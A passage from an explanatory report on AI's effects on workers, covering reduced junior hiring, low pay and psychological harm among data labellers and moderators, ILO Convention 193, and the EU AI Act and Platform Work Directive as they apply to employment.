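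The finding doesn't explain the whole fall in technical hiring. At firms that never adopted Copilot during the study, monthly hiring also fell, from 2.7% of the workforce in January 2022 to 1.8% in December 2024. The estimates apply to large firms, and junior engineers they turn down may find work at smaller companies. Dillon works for Microsoft, which sells Copilot, but a finding that Copilot reduces entry-level hiring is unlikely to help sell it.

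The firms also became choosier when hiring experienced engineers. Within a year of the review, these hires had about 1.3 more years of potential experience and were 4.7 percentage points more likely to have a master's degree or doctorate. Engineers normally get that experience by starting as juniors. If enough firms stop training beginners, the occupation can lose skills even if no individual engineer forgets any. The data end in June 2025, too early to show whether this is happening.

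## Harm to data labellers and content moderators

Junior engineers may lose job openings because of the way employers use a finished AI product. Data workers face low pay and psychological injury while making and maintaining such products. Their tasks change over a system's life:

- Before training, they clean and label data. A worker might outline pedestrians in photographs for a driverless car, or mark a passage of text as hate speech.
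- During tuning, they rate what a model produces. A worker might compare two answers to the same question, and the developer then adjusts the model to give more answers like the better one.
- After release, moderators decide which posts, images and videos can stay online. SOMO, a Dutch organisation that researches multinational companies, notes that data workers also test chatbots already in use, checking for false information or instructions for self-harm.

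Some data workers pick up single tasks on online platforms, while others have jobs at outsourcing companies. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2025) points out that platforms manage workers with software, whereas outsourcing companies use human managers.

### The labels behind ChatGPT's filter

*OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), published in *TIME*, describes one such project. In November 2021, OpenAI began sending tens of thousands of passages of text to Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing company with staff in Nairobi. Many passages described child sexual abuse, murder or torture in detail. About three dozen workers labelled them so that OpenAI could train a detector for such text. OpenAI built the detector into ChatGPT and said the work also helped to remove toxic material from training data.

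OpenAI paid Sama \$12.50 an hour for the work. The workers took home between about \$1.32 and \$2 an hour, when the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was \$1.52. Sama gave a higher range, \$1.46 to \$3.74, and said the \$12.50 also had to cover infrastructure, benefits and supervisors. The most junior labellers, who made up most of the team, earned a basic salary of about \$170 a month, plus roughly \$70 because the material was explicit.

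The two sides also disagreed about the workload. Three employees said they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said 70. Some passages ran to well over 1,000 words, and a worker labelling 250 per shift would have about two minutes for each, compared with nearly eight minutes at 70.

All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the job had scarred them mentally. They were entitled to counselling but found the sessions rare and unhelpful, partly because of pressure to keep working. Sama replied that licensed therapists were available at any time. Perrigo had payslips and internal documents, so the evidence on pay is strong, but four interviews can't show how many of the three dozen workers suffered lasting injury.

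In February 2022 Sama ended all its work for OpenAI, eight months early. It had just begun a separate project to collect sexual and violent images, and according to a billing document, some of the 1,400 images it delivered showed child sexual abuse. Sama blamed additional instructions from OpenAI. OpenAI said there had been a miscommunication and that it had never wanted such images. The cancellation ended the workers' exposure to the material, but most of them lost their \$70 bonus, more than a quarter of their basic salary and bonus combined, and others lost their jobs.

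### Pay, health and secrecy in later research

Later studies cover more workers and countries, but none can precisely estimate how common each problem is, because companies rarely disclose who labels their data and researchers have no complete list of workers to sample from.

WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) gives preliminary results from a survey of 57 Kenyan workers, which the wage-research group ran with the country's Data Labelers Association. Most earned at least the minimum wage for similar jobs (94% of the women and 72% of the men), but only two in ten men and no women earned WageIndicator's "Living Tariff", which covers the cost of living plus the costs that self-employed people pay themselves, such as insurance, electricity and internet access. A company can therefore pay the minimum wage and still leave its workers short of money. Scale AI, a large data-labelling company,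 defends its pay on the grounds that its hourly rates match or exceed the minimum wage where it operates (AFP, 2025).

Hourly rates overstate what workers earn when some of their time is unpaid. The women in the Kenyan survey worked an average of 20 unpaid hours a month, which would reduce real hourly earnings by 11% for a worker with 160 paid hours. In a survey of 160 data workers in the United States, published by the communications workers' union CWA, 66% spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. A quarter relied on public assistance, so inadequate pay isn't confined to low-wage countries.

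Six in ten of the Kenyan respondents found the work mentally exhausting. Even in a random sample of 57, that figure would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, and this sample wasn't random. The survey took place while Meta, Facebook's owner, was ending its contract with Sama, and more than 1,000 workers lost their jobs as a result. Nine in ten respondents were worried about their future, which may have caused some of the exhaustion.

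Other research describes more serious injury. Brookings cites a 2025 survey of 76 workers in Colombia, Ghana and Kenya by the labour rights organisation Equidem, which recorded 60 incidents of psychological harm, including depression, panic attacks and post-traumatic stress disorder. The figure counts incidents, so it doesn't give the share of workers who became ill. According to a summary by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, some of Equidem's interviewees had to respond to 1,000 images a day, or one every 36 seconds over a ten-hour day.

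Scale AI says it warns workers about disturbing topics in advance, lets them stop a task at any time, and offers mental-health resources. The right to stop would protect workers only if they could use it without losing pay or future tasks. AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators* includes testimony that moderators could lose money for missing performance targets even when the content was complex and unclear. One of three reports on data workers by GIZ (2026), Germany's development agency, is about algorithmic management, so people who help build AI systems may themselves be managed by AI.

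Non-disclosure agreements can also make psychological harm harder to treat. Jacobin's *The Hidden Human Cost of AI Moderation* (2025) quotes a Colombian moderator who has nightmares about the content but fears that discussing it in therapy would break such an agreement. Workers often don't know who their client is, so they can't refuse the work on principle or ask the client for better conditions. Tech Policy Press describes gig workers in Africa who unknowingly worked for a secret US military unit through Appen, one of the largest data-work platforms.

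To make the industry more visible, Pidoux and colleagues mapped 17 major firms with operations in 43 of Africa's 55 countries and collected 81 questionnaires from workers. They found short-term contracts, routine overwork and wages below national averages in different companies and countries.

Five of the eight researchers belong to the steering committee of the African Content Moderators Union and used to work for Sama or Majorel, another outsourcing company. Their experience helped them choose questions an outsider might miss. But they designed the questionnaire to support the union's organising, and workers with complaints may have been more willing to answer it. The study is good evidence that poor conditions extend well beyond one company, but weaker evidence of how many workers experience them.

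### Harm from a product that works

The Kenyan workers' labels would improve ChatGPT's results on a test of its output, because they helped to train a detector that blocks toxic text. Even a perfect product, however, would not change what the workers remember or what they were paid. A taxonomy that starts with the behaviour of a deployed system therefore gives its users no reason to consider the labellers.

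A lifecycle taxonomy at least has a stage in which to look for harm to data labellers and content moderators, as *LLM Harms* does. But Suresh and Guttag's pipeline leaves out harm to labellers even though it includes labelling.

A taxonomy organised by deployment context can also include data workers if the analyst treats the labelling software as the deployed system. Suppose a platform's software assigns images to workers and suspends anyone whose labels often differ from other people's. The platform is then the deployer, the worker is a user, and an unfair suspension is an ordinary case of algorithmic management. An analyst who starts instead with the driverless car that will eventually use the images will miss the suspended worker.

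"Pre-deployment" is also only partly accurate, because a moderator deals with posts on a service that is already running. Pidoux and colleagues note that moderators' decisions also become data for training automated detectors. When a moderator removes a violent video, the decision both moderates the current service and labels an example for the next detector. A timing code that allows only one answer can record only one of these functions.

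Lifecycle stages can divide a single job. A worker might label text for an unreleased model in the morning and test a released chatbot in the afternoon, for the same employer and at the same wage. Someone applying the taxonomy strictly would record her low pay twice, once as pre-deployment and once as post-deployment, although one pay rise would remedy both. The stage is more informative about exposure to disturbing material, because a company preparing training data can often leave out the worst of it or spread the work over several months, while a moderator has to deal with whatever people post that day.

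Some of the harm continues after workers leave. They can still have nightmares, and their experience may count for little in other industries. WageIndicator describes Edwin Mwaura, a Kenyan with eight years in data labelling, who finds that employers outside the industry don't recognise his skills.

### Following firms and contracts

Supply-chain analysis follows the organisations that contribute to an AI system and the contracts between them. Cobbe, Veale and Singh argued for it in 2023 on the grounds that several organisations linked by data flows now often produce a system's results together, so holding them accountable requires examining those links.

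Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, ask who in such a chain can obtain a remedy. In their invented example, a company updates software that transcribes doctors' speech, which improves it overall but makes it get some medical terms wrong for doctors with certain accents. Another company's tool uses the resulting records to predict sepsis, so its predictions get worse and several hospitals drop it. The second company may never have heard of the firm whose update caused the loss.

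If one company owned both tools, it could repair the fault itself but would have little reason to admit the mistake or compensate anyone. If independent companies supplied them, a hospital could switch to another sepsis tool, but the new one might rely on the same faulty records.

Hopkins and colleagues distinguish four responses to harm. The right-hand column applies them to the Kenyan labellers.

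| Response | Aim | For the labellers |
|---|---|---|
| Recourse | Stop the harm | Sama ended the OpenAI work, which also cost workers income |
| Repair | Return the person to their earlier condition | Effective treatment, and help with finding other work |
| Reparation | Compensate the person | Damages for injury, or back pay |
| Prevention | Stop the harm from occurring | Limits on exposure and a minimum wage in OpenAI's contract with Sama |

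Workers get a remedy only if someone is able to provide it and is either willing to or under enough pressure. A labeller on a short contract can apply little pressure alone, which is a good reason for workers to organise.

The analysis by Hopkins and colleagues also has a gap, because none of its nine mechanisms of harm concerns pay or working conditions. It lists six roles in the chain: infrastructure providers, data providers, model providers, intermediaries, companies that serve users, and users. Labelling appears only as a service that firms sell. An analyst can find out who hired Sama by following the contracts between companies, but must also read Sama's contracts with its staff to learn what happened to the labellers.

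### Whether a long chain leaves anyone responsible

The main objection to describing AI as a supply chain is that it gives every company somebody else to blame. Hopkins and colleagues themselves warn of a "nobody's fault" environment. In a 2023 study, Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers and found signs of one. The engineers often regarded the questions in ethical guidelines as outside their power or responsibility, and left some of those questions to people earlier or later in the chain.

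OpenAI's response to *TIME* fits this pattern. It said that Sama was responsible for workers' pay and mental health, and that it had understood that Sama offered one-to-one counselling and limited exposure to explicit content. Sama pointed to all the costs that OpenAI's hourly rate had to cover.

But a client that doesn't employ the workers can still strongly influence their conditions. Suppose OpenAI had paid Sama \$1.32 more per hour and Sama had passed all of it on. Ignoring tax, this would have doubled the lowest take-home pay and raised OpenAI's hourly price by about 11%. The contracts were worth about \$200,000, enough for 16,000 hours at \$12.50, so the raise would have cost about \$21,000 in total.

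Pidoux and colleagues cite research suggesting that conditions at outsourcing companies can improve when clients demand it. Joan Kinyua, president of the Data Labelers Association, told WageIndicator that people who work directly for Meta tend to be well paid, while wages for outsourced work are extremely low. The two groups may do different jobs, so the contrast doesn't prove that direct employment would raise labellers' pay, but Meta's contractors could reasonably ask about the difference.

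Hopkins and colleagues reply that people design supply chains and could design them differently. For instance, a contract could name the company that pays for treatment or require the client to keep records of who did the work. Courts and lawmakers can also hold more than one company responsible. Moderators in Spain, Kenya and Ghana have taken legal action against Meta over working conditions and alleged psychological harm, according to AFP.

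Whether workers can bring such claims against the client matters a great deal. *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that Sama is closing down and selling its assets. A worker who wins a case against a company in liquidation has to share whatever is left with its other creditors, while Sama's former clients Meta and OpenAI still have plenty of money.

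Clients who are made liable can move the work to a country with weaker rules. The 1,000 redundancies after Meta ended its contract with Sama show how many jobs can depend on a single client, whatever Meta's reasons were. Common international standards would reduce the advantage of moving.

### What the 2026 convention on platform work covers

On 12 June 2026 the International Labour Conference, the annual meeting of the UN's International Labour Organization (ILO), adopted Convention 193, the first global treaty on platform work. The vote was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), the United States and New Zealand voted against it and the United Kingdom abstained. Any ILO member can ratify the treaty, whereas the EU's Platform Work Directive applies only to work in the EU.

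Human Rights Watch says that the ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) covers online data labelling and content moderation. That is correct for work through platforms, but may not be for every data worker. The convention defines a digital labour platform as an organisation that uses automated decision-making systems to organise or facilitate paid work at somebody's request. It covers people who label images through such a platform, whether they are employees or self-employed, and people who get the platform's work through a subcontractor.

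It is harder to say whether the treaty covers a salaried moderator with a human supervisor at an outsourcing company. The company might count as a platform if its software decided who received which task. Otherwise the moderator would probably fall outside the treaty, since running a social network doesn't make Meta a digital labour platform. Many of the Africans Pidoux and colleagues studied work for outsourcing companies, so the treaty's reach could depend heavily on how national governments and courts interpret its definition of a platform.

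The treaty requires governments to take measures to prevent occupational diseases and other injuries to health among the data workers it covers, including the self-employed. These workers must also be able to leave a situation that they reasonably believe poses an "imminent and serious danger" to their life or health. De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, argues that an online worker could use this right to avoid harmful content. The wording better suits someone who opens a video of a murder than someone who gradually becomes ill from reading 200 disturbing passages a day. The general duty to prevent disease is more useful for gradual harm of this kind.

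The rules on pay are weaker for the self-employed. Employees must receive at least any minimum wage that applies to them, but governments only have to consider extending that protection to other platform workers. Governments must also make sure that platforms classify workers correctly, based mainly on how the work is done and paid for. This could help labellers whom a platform has wrongly classified as self-employed.

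Before the vote, Salim Wagner, Miceli and colleagues had asked in *Data Work in the ILO Platform Labor Convention* for an explicit reference to mental health, limits on non-disclosure agreements, and pay for time spent waiting and training. The final text includes none of these. Its general language on health could still cover psychological injury, but the text gives the Colombian moderator no clear permission to talk to a therapist and the Kenyan women no clear right to be paid for their 20 extra hours. The ILO had also planned a non-binding recommendation with more detailed guidance, but the negotiators ran out of time.

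The treaty binds only countries that ratify it. It takes effect a year after two countries have ratified it, so it can't be in force before June 2027. If Kenya ratified it, Kenya would have to apply it to platforms and intermediaries operating in the country and to people working there. If Kenya allowed intermediaries, it would also have to divide responsibilities between them and the platforms. This partly answers the "nobody's fault" objection, although each government can choose its own division and might still assign most of the responsibility to a contractor with few assets.

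Enforcement across borders may be harder. Under the treaty, the law of the country where people do the work should "preferably" apply, taking the contract into account. Suppose a platform owes a labeller in Nairobi \$60, and her contract requires her to bring any claim in California. A lawyer there could cost more than the claim is worth. De Stefano argues that governments can't give effect to such a clause, because the treaty also requires easy access to effective remedies. This reading is persuasive, but De Stefano assisted the workers' side in the negotiations, and a platform's lawyers will probably put more weight on the word "preferably".

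## European law on AI at work

Whereas the ILO treaty protects people according to how they find work, the European Union's AI Act, published in 2024, classifies most AI systems by intended purpose, meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions and advertising. The Act is therefore a taxonomy by deployment context with legal consequences. It also has a separate scheme for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, whose providers have some duties regardless of how customers use the models.

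### Banned and high-risk uses

The EU AI Act bans a few uses of AI and allows high-risk uses on strict conditions. For some other uses, it requires only disclosure, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot. Most systems fall into none of these groups.

The AI Act's banned uses include inferring workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. A call centre may not use software to detect boredom in its staff's voices. A haulage company may use a camera to detect when a driver is falling asleep, because the Act treats tiredness as a physical state, not an emotion. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains that the ban applies only if all its conditions are met, including that the system is used in a workplace or in education. In most other settings, emotion recognition is legal but classed as high-risk.

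Annex III of the Act, which the website artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, lists high-risk uses in eight areas. Its entry on employment covers AI intended for:

- recruiting or selecting people, including targeted job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates
- decisions about the terms of work, promotion or dismissal
- allocating tasks on the basis of people's behaviour or personal traits
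- monitoring and evaluating workers' performance and behaviour.

The reason, according to Recital 57 of the Act, is that these systems may appreciably affect people's career prospects, livelihoods and rights.

The same technology can be high-risk for one user and not for another. The European Commission's *Employment*, an online guide with examples, classes a tool that ranks CVs for recruiters as high-risk, but not a tool that helps applicants improve their own CVs. A system that gives the best shifts to workers with good ratings is high-risk. A system that tracks parcels and alerts an employee when one goes the wrong way is not, because it helps the employee without evaluating anyone.

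The Commission interprets termination broadly. In one of its examples, a tutoring platform suspends self-employed teachers whose score stays below 4 out of 5 for three weeks, and closes their accounts if it doesn't recover. The Commission counts this as termination because the teachers lose their work, whatever the platform calls it.

A system in one of the eight areas can escape the high-risk rules if it only performs a narrow procedural task, prepares for or improves on a human's work, or looks for patterns in past decisions. A system that profiles people doesn't qualify for this exemption, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's (2026) account of the Commission's draft guidelines. Adding a human reviewer doesn't in itself change the classification, as McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* notes, so the retailer can't avoid the rules by having a recruiter approve every ranking.

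The exemption could still allow some harm. The Commission exempts software that only extracts information from CVs and files it in a database for recruiters to search. If that software wrongly records parental leave as unemployment, a recruiter who searches for continuously employed candidates will miss the women affected, much as if a ranking tool had put them last.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative has sorted the reported incidents in its tracker by the Act's tiers. It puts 3% in the banned tier and 35% in the high-risk tier, which leaves 62% for the tiers with light duties or none. The most common type of system in these incidents makes deepfake videos, which helps explain why that last share is so large.

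### Duties across the lifecycle

Whether a system is high-risk depends on its deployment context, but the resulting duties are organised largely by lifecycle stage. Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, a regulator, notes in *High-risk AI systems* that providers must manage risk throughout the lifecycle. The table lists the main duties for a tool that ranks CVs.

| Stage | The tool's provider | The employer |
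|---|---|---|
| Design | Identify and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | None |
| Data | Use relevant, representative data and check it for bias | None |
| Building | Document the system, make it keep logs, and design it so that people can oversee it | None |
| Testing | Test accuracy, robustness and security, and assess conformity with the Act | None |
| Release | Supply instructions and register the system | Tell workers and their representatives before using it at work |
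| Operation | Monitor the system, correct faults and report serious incidents | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, keep logs, and tell applicants about its use |

For employment systems, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, without an outside body.

The data duties address the skewed ratings behind the biased CV screen. The Act is less clear about the Christmas cut-off, when the retailer raised the pass mark and let through far fewer women. Article 26, which lists the duties of deployers, requires the retailer to monitor the tool according to the provider's instructions. The retailer has to compare men's and women's pass rates after every change if those instructions call for it, but the article doesn't specifically require this otherwise. Some deployers must also assess effects on fundamental rights before they use a high-risk system. This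 duty mainly applies to public bodies, companies that provide public services, and certain uses by banks and insurers, and doesn't cover an ordinary shop that hires staff.

### General-purpose models

A general-purpose model can perform many different tasks, so it has no single intended purpose to classify. The Act requires its provider to:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and can't do
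- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

These duties are the same whether customers use the model to translate menus or to rank job applicants. EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's agency for safety at work, lists separate annexes for the documentation given to the authorities and the information given to other companies.

Providers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. They must reduce any "systemic risk", report serious incidents and protect the models against theft or tampering. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations, regardless of how the model is used.

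The Act places duties on both the model's provider and the companies that build on the model, so it does not settle the dispute over whether safety depends on the model or on the setting where it is used.

### Who answers for a CV-ranking tool

Suppose a software firm builds a CV-ranking tool on another company's general-purpose model and sells it to the retailer. Once the high-risk rules apply, the duties would divide as follows:

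- **The model provider** documents the model and explains its capabilities and limits to the firm. It doesn't have to test how the model ranks CVs just because somebody might use it for hiring.
- **The firm** is the provider of a high-risk system and has all the duties in the middle column of the table.
- **The retailer** is the deployer and has the duties in the right-hand column.

The firm and the model provider must also agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the firm needs to comply.

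An employer also takes on the provider's duties under Article 25, in the European Commission's consolidated text, if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one that remains high-risk, or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk.

Suppose the retailer finds the tool too crude and connects a general-purpose model that reads each CV and adds up to 20 points to the score. A modification is substantial if the original provider didn't plan for it in the conformity assessment and it affects compliance with the high-risk requirements. The retailer's change is very probably substantial, since nobody has tested whether the extra points favour men. The retailer would then become the provider, and would have to document and test the combined system before using it. If the original provider had built the connection and assessed the tool with that model attached,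 the retailer would remain a deployer.

The firm would no longer be the provider of the modified tool, but it would still have to give the retailer its technical documentation, describe known limitations and failure modes, and provide access for testing.

An employer can become a provider without writing any code. If its personnel department sets up an ordinary chatbot to rank applicants, the employer has arguably given the chatbot a high-risk purpose. The chatbot's original provider can avoid the duty to help the employer by clearly stating in advance that customers must not turn the system into a high-risk one. The employer would then have all of a provider's duties without the documents it needs to carry them out. It could still ask for the general information that model providers owe to companies building on their models, but that is unlikely to show how the chatbot treats a career gap.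 An employer would therefore do better to buy a tool designed for hiring.

These roles are also hard to separate in practice. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, distinguishes model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. A retailer that fine-tunes a model on its own hiring records, connects it to the tool and uses it would be a fine-tuner, integrator and deployer at once. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) notes that real value chains are often far more complex and changeable than the roles in the Act.

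The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the model provider, while national authorities supervise the firm and the retailer. If the model provider also made the CV tool, the AI Office would supervise the tool as well, but a national authority would still supervise the retailer.

### What applies in December 2026

The retailer can use its CV tool today without meeting any of the high-risk duties. These were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) postponed them by sixteen months for employment and the other areas in Annex III. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended timetable.

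| Start date | Main provisions |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans, including emotion recognition at work, and duties on AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models (those with older models have until August 2027) |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including openness about chatbots |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material |
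| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for employment and other areas in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The delay covers the classification rules, the provider's duties and the employer's duty to tell workers about a system. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when an employer uses a high-risk system to make a decision that seriously affects them. That right isn't listed among the postponed provisions, but it depends on the high-risk category, and the rules for that category don't apply yet. It is therefore unclear whether a rejected applicant could use the right before December 2027. Existing laws against discrimination still apply to the CV tool.

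Older systems are exempt for longer. If the firm sells the first copy of its tool in November 2027, it can keep selling identical copies without meeting the high-risk requirements, and employers using them are exempt too. The exemption ends when the firm significantly changes the design, which gives it a reason not to redesign an old tool even when doing so would make the tool fairer. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. This would include a job-matching system like the one the Dutch employment service wanted to buy.

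The Omnibus made other changes that affect workplaces:

- Employers and providers no longer have to ensure that their staff know enough about AI. They must take measures to support that knowledge, but needn't guarantee any particular level.
- Employers may process sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnicity or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect bias. They don't have to look for bias under this provision. Sex isn't in the sensitive category, so the retailer never needed special permission to count women.
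- AI in machinery, which could include a warehouse robot, now comes mainly under the EU's machinery rules. The Commission must add matching safety requirements to those rules by August 2028.

### Algorithmic management

The biased CV screen affects people before they are hired, while algorithmic management affects them every day at work. It isn't limited to delivery apps. MindLounge's *Is the algorithm your boss?* (2026) describes an OECD survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in countries including France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Japan. The OECD counts software as algorithmic management even if it only partly automates a manager's tasks or doesn't use AI.

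A survey of managers is a reasonable way to learn which tools companies use, though managers may not know everything the software records. It is a poor way to measure injury, stress or pay, because workers are the ones being hurried. Detecting those effects would take workers' accounts, medical and payroll records, and preferably a comparison of similar workplaces before and after one of them introduces the software.

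The link with pay is clearest on platforms. In one of the Commission's examples, a ride-hailing company lowers a driver's pay coefficient for poor ratings or slow trips. Suppose a driver makes 40 trips a week at €9 each, and the software lowers the coefficient from 1 to 0.9. Weekly pay drops from €360 to €324. The driver can try to recover the €36 by driving faster, so the pay rule also creates a risk of injury.

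Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) report in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that about 43 million people in the EU work through platforms, and that many earn less than the minimum wage and have no sick pay or injury insurance. The platforms' software can't be the only cause of the low pay, because platforms usually treat these people as self-employed, and a self-employed courier generally has no right to a minimum wage even if a human dispatcher assigns every delivery. A study that compared couriers with salaried drivers would therefore have to separate the algorithm's effect from the contract's.

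### The Platform Work Directive

The EU adopted the Platform Work Directive in 2024. If the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls a person's work, the law must presume that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. The directive's other main part imposes duties on algorithmic transparency, which the European Commission's *Future of Work in Europe* describes as the EU's first.

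Platforms must tell people about the automated systems that monitor them or make decisions about them. Workers can ask for a human review of significant decisions and contest those that affect their working conditions, as The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reports. A human must decide whether to suspend or close an account. Under the AI Act alone, the tutoring platform could leave that decision to its software if it met the requirements for high-risk systems.

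Platforms also may not process personal data about a worker's emotional or psychological state. This rule is stricter than the AI Act's ban because it has no exception for systems an employer describes as safety measures.

Most of these rules on software also protect self-employed people. But the duty to assess whether automated systems endanger workers' health, including through stress, covers only employees, so a courier's contract can affect their protection from injury as well as their pay.

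The AI Act applies directly throughout the EU, whereas each country has to write a directive into its own law. The deadline for doing this with the Platform Work Directive was 2 December 2026. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026) reports that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met it. About ten other countries had finished consulting employers and unions or had published plans. Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of the directive.

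Countries that missed the deadline risk fines, but these do little to help a courier in Berlin or Paris, who generally can't rely on an untransposed directive in a claim against a private company. *Only four EU countries met the deadline* (Stawiska, 2026) also reports union warnings that some governments plan to weaken existing labour laws as they transpose the directive. Governments can't use the directive to justify lowering workers' general level of protection, but they can give another reason.

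### Power, cost and responsibility

Scholars object that the AI Act treats work as a question of product safety. Yusifli, a doctoral researcher who studied the drafting history of the high-risk rules, argues that this approach does not address the unequal power of employers and workers, and calls for additional workplace rules. For example, Article 26 requires a warehouse to tell its workers that software will monitor them, but gives them no right to refuse it. The University of Essex's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Observatory for the World of Work* also argues that neither labour law alone nor a separate category for employment in technology law is enough, because the same person is a worker, a consumer and a citizen.

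Defenders of the Act can reply that it sets a minimum. It allows countries to adopt laws and encourage collective agreements that protect workers better, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Recital 92 also preserves existing duties to inform and consult workers about decisions to introduce AI. This is a good answer where unions are strong, but in a workplace with no union or works council, workers may get only the minimum.

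Companies have the opposite complaint. The Omnibus refers to a compliance burden "heavier than expected", which its recitals attribute to delays in publishing technical standards and setting up national authorities. A small firm would struggle to prove that its CV tool meets the requirements before the standards for measuring it are published. But the Omnibus also postpones simple duties that hardly need a technical standard, such as telling workers about a system.

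Both schemes mostly leave out job loss. Annex III covers software that helps decide whom to dismiss, but not an agent that replaces a clerk by paying invoices correctly. According to the Omnibus, the high-risk requirements address risks such as bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency. An agent can replace a clerk without having any of these faults.

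The rules on systemic risk look more promising because they refer to effects on "society as a whole", which might include a sudden loss of jobs. But a model provider can't control whether an accounting firm replaces the juniors who leave. The usual reply is that employment policy should deal with unemployment. Duties to consult can at least give existing staff a say, but nobody consults the graduates whom the firm never hires.

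The Act also does little for workers outside the company that uses the system. It regulates labelling as part of data quality, so a provider may have to document how workers labelled the training data, but not what they earned or whether the material made them ill.

Subcontracted couriers are closer to the company that controls the software, but many still have no contract with it. Bronowicka and Kocher (2026), in *Employees without Employers*, describe this as a structural problem in German food delivery and support a ban on subcontracted labour. The Bundesrat, which represents Germany's state governments, has suggested requiring platforms to employ their couriers directly. The directive is milder. Countries must give people who work through intermediaries the same protection as those who contract with the platform, and where appropriate they must make both the platform and the intermediary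 liable. A courier whose subcontractor disappears without paying could then claim the wages from the platform, but only in a country that has passed the necessary law.
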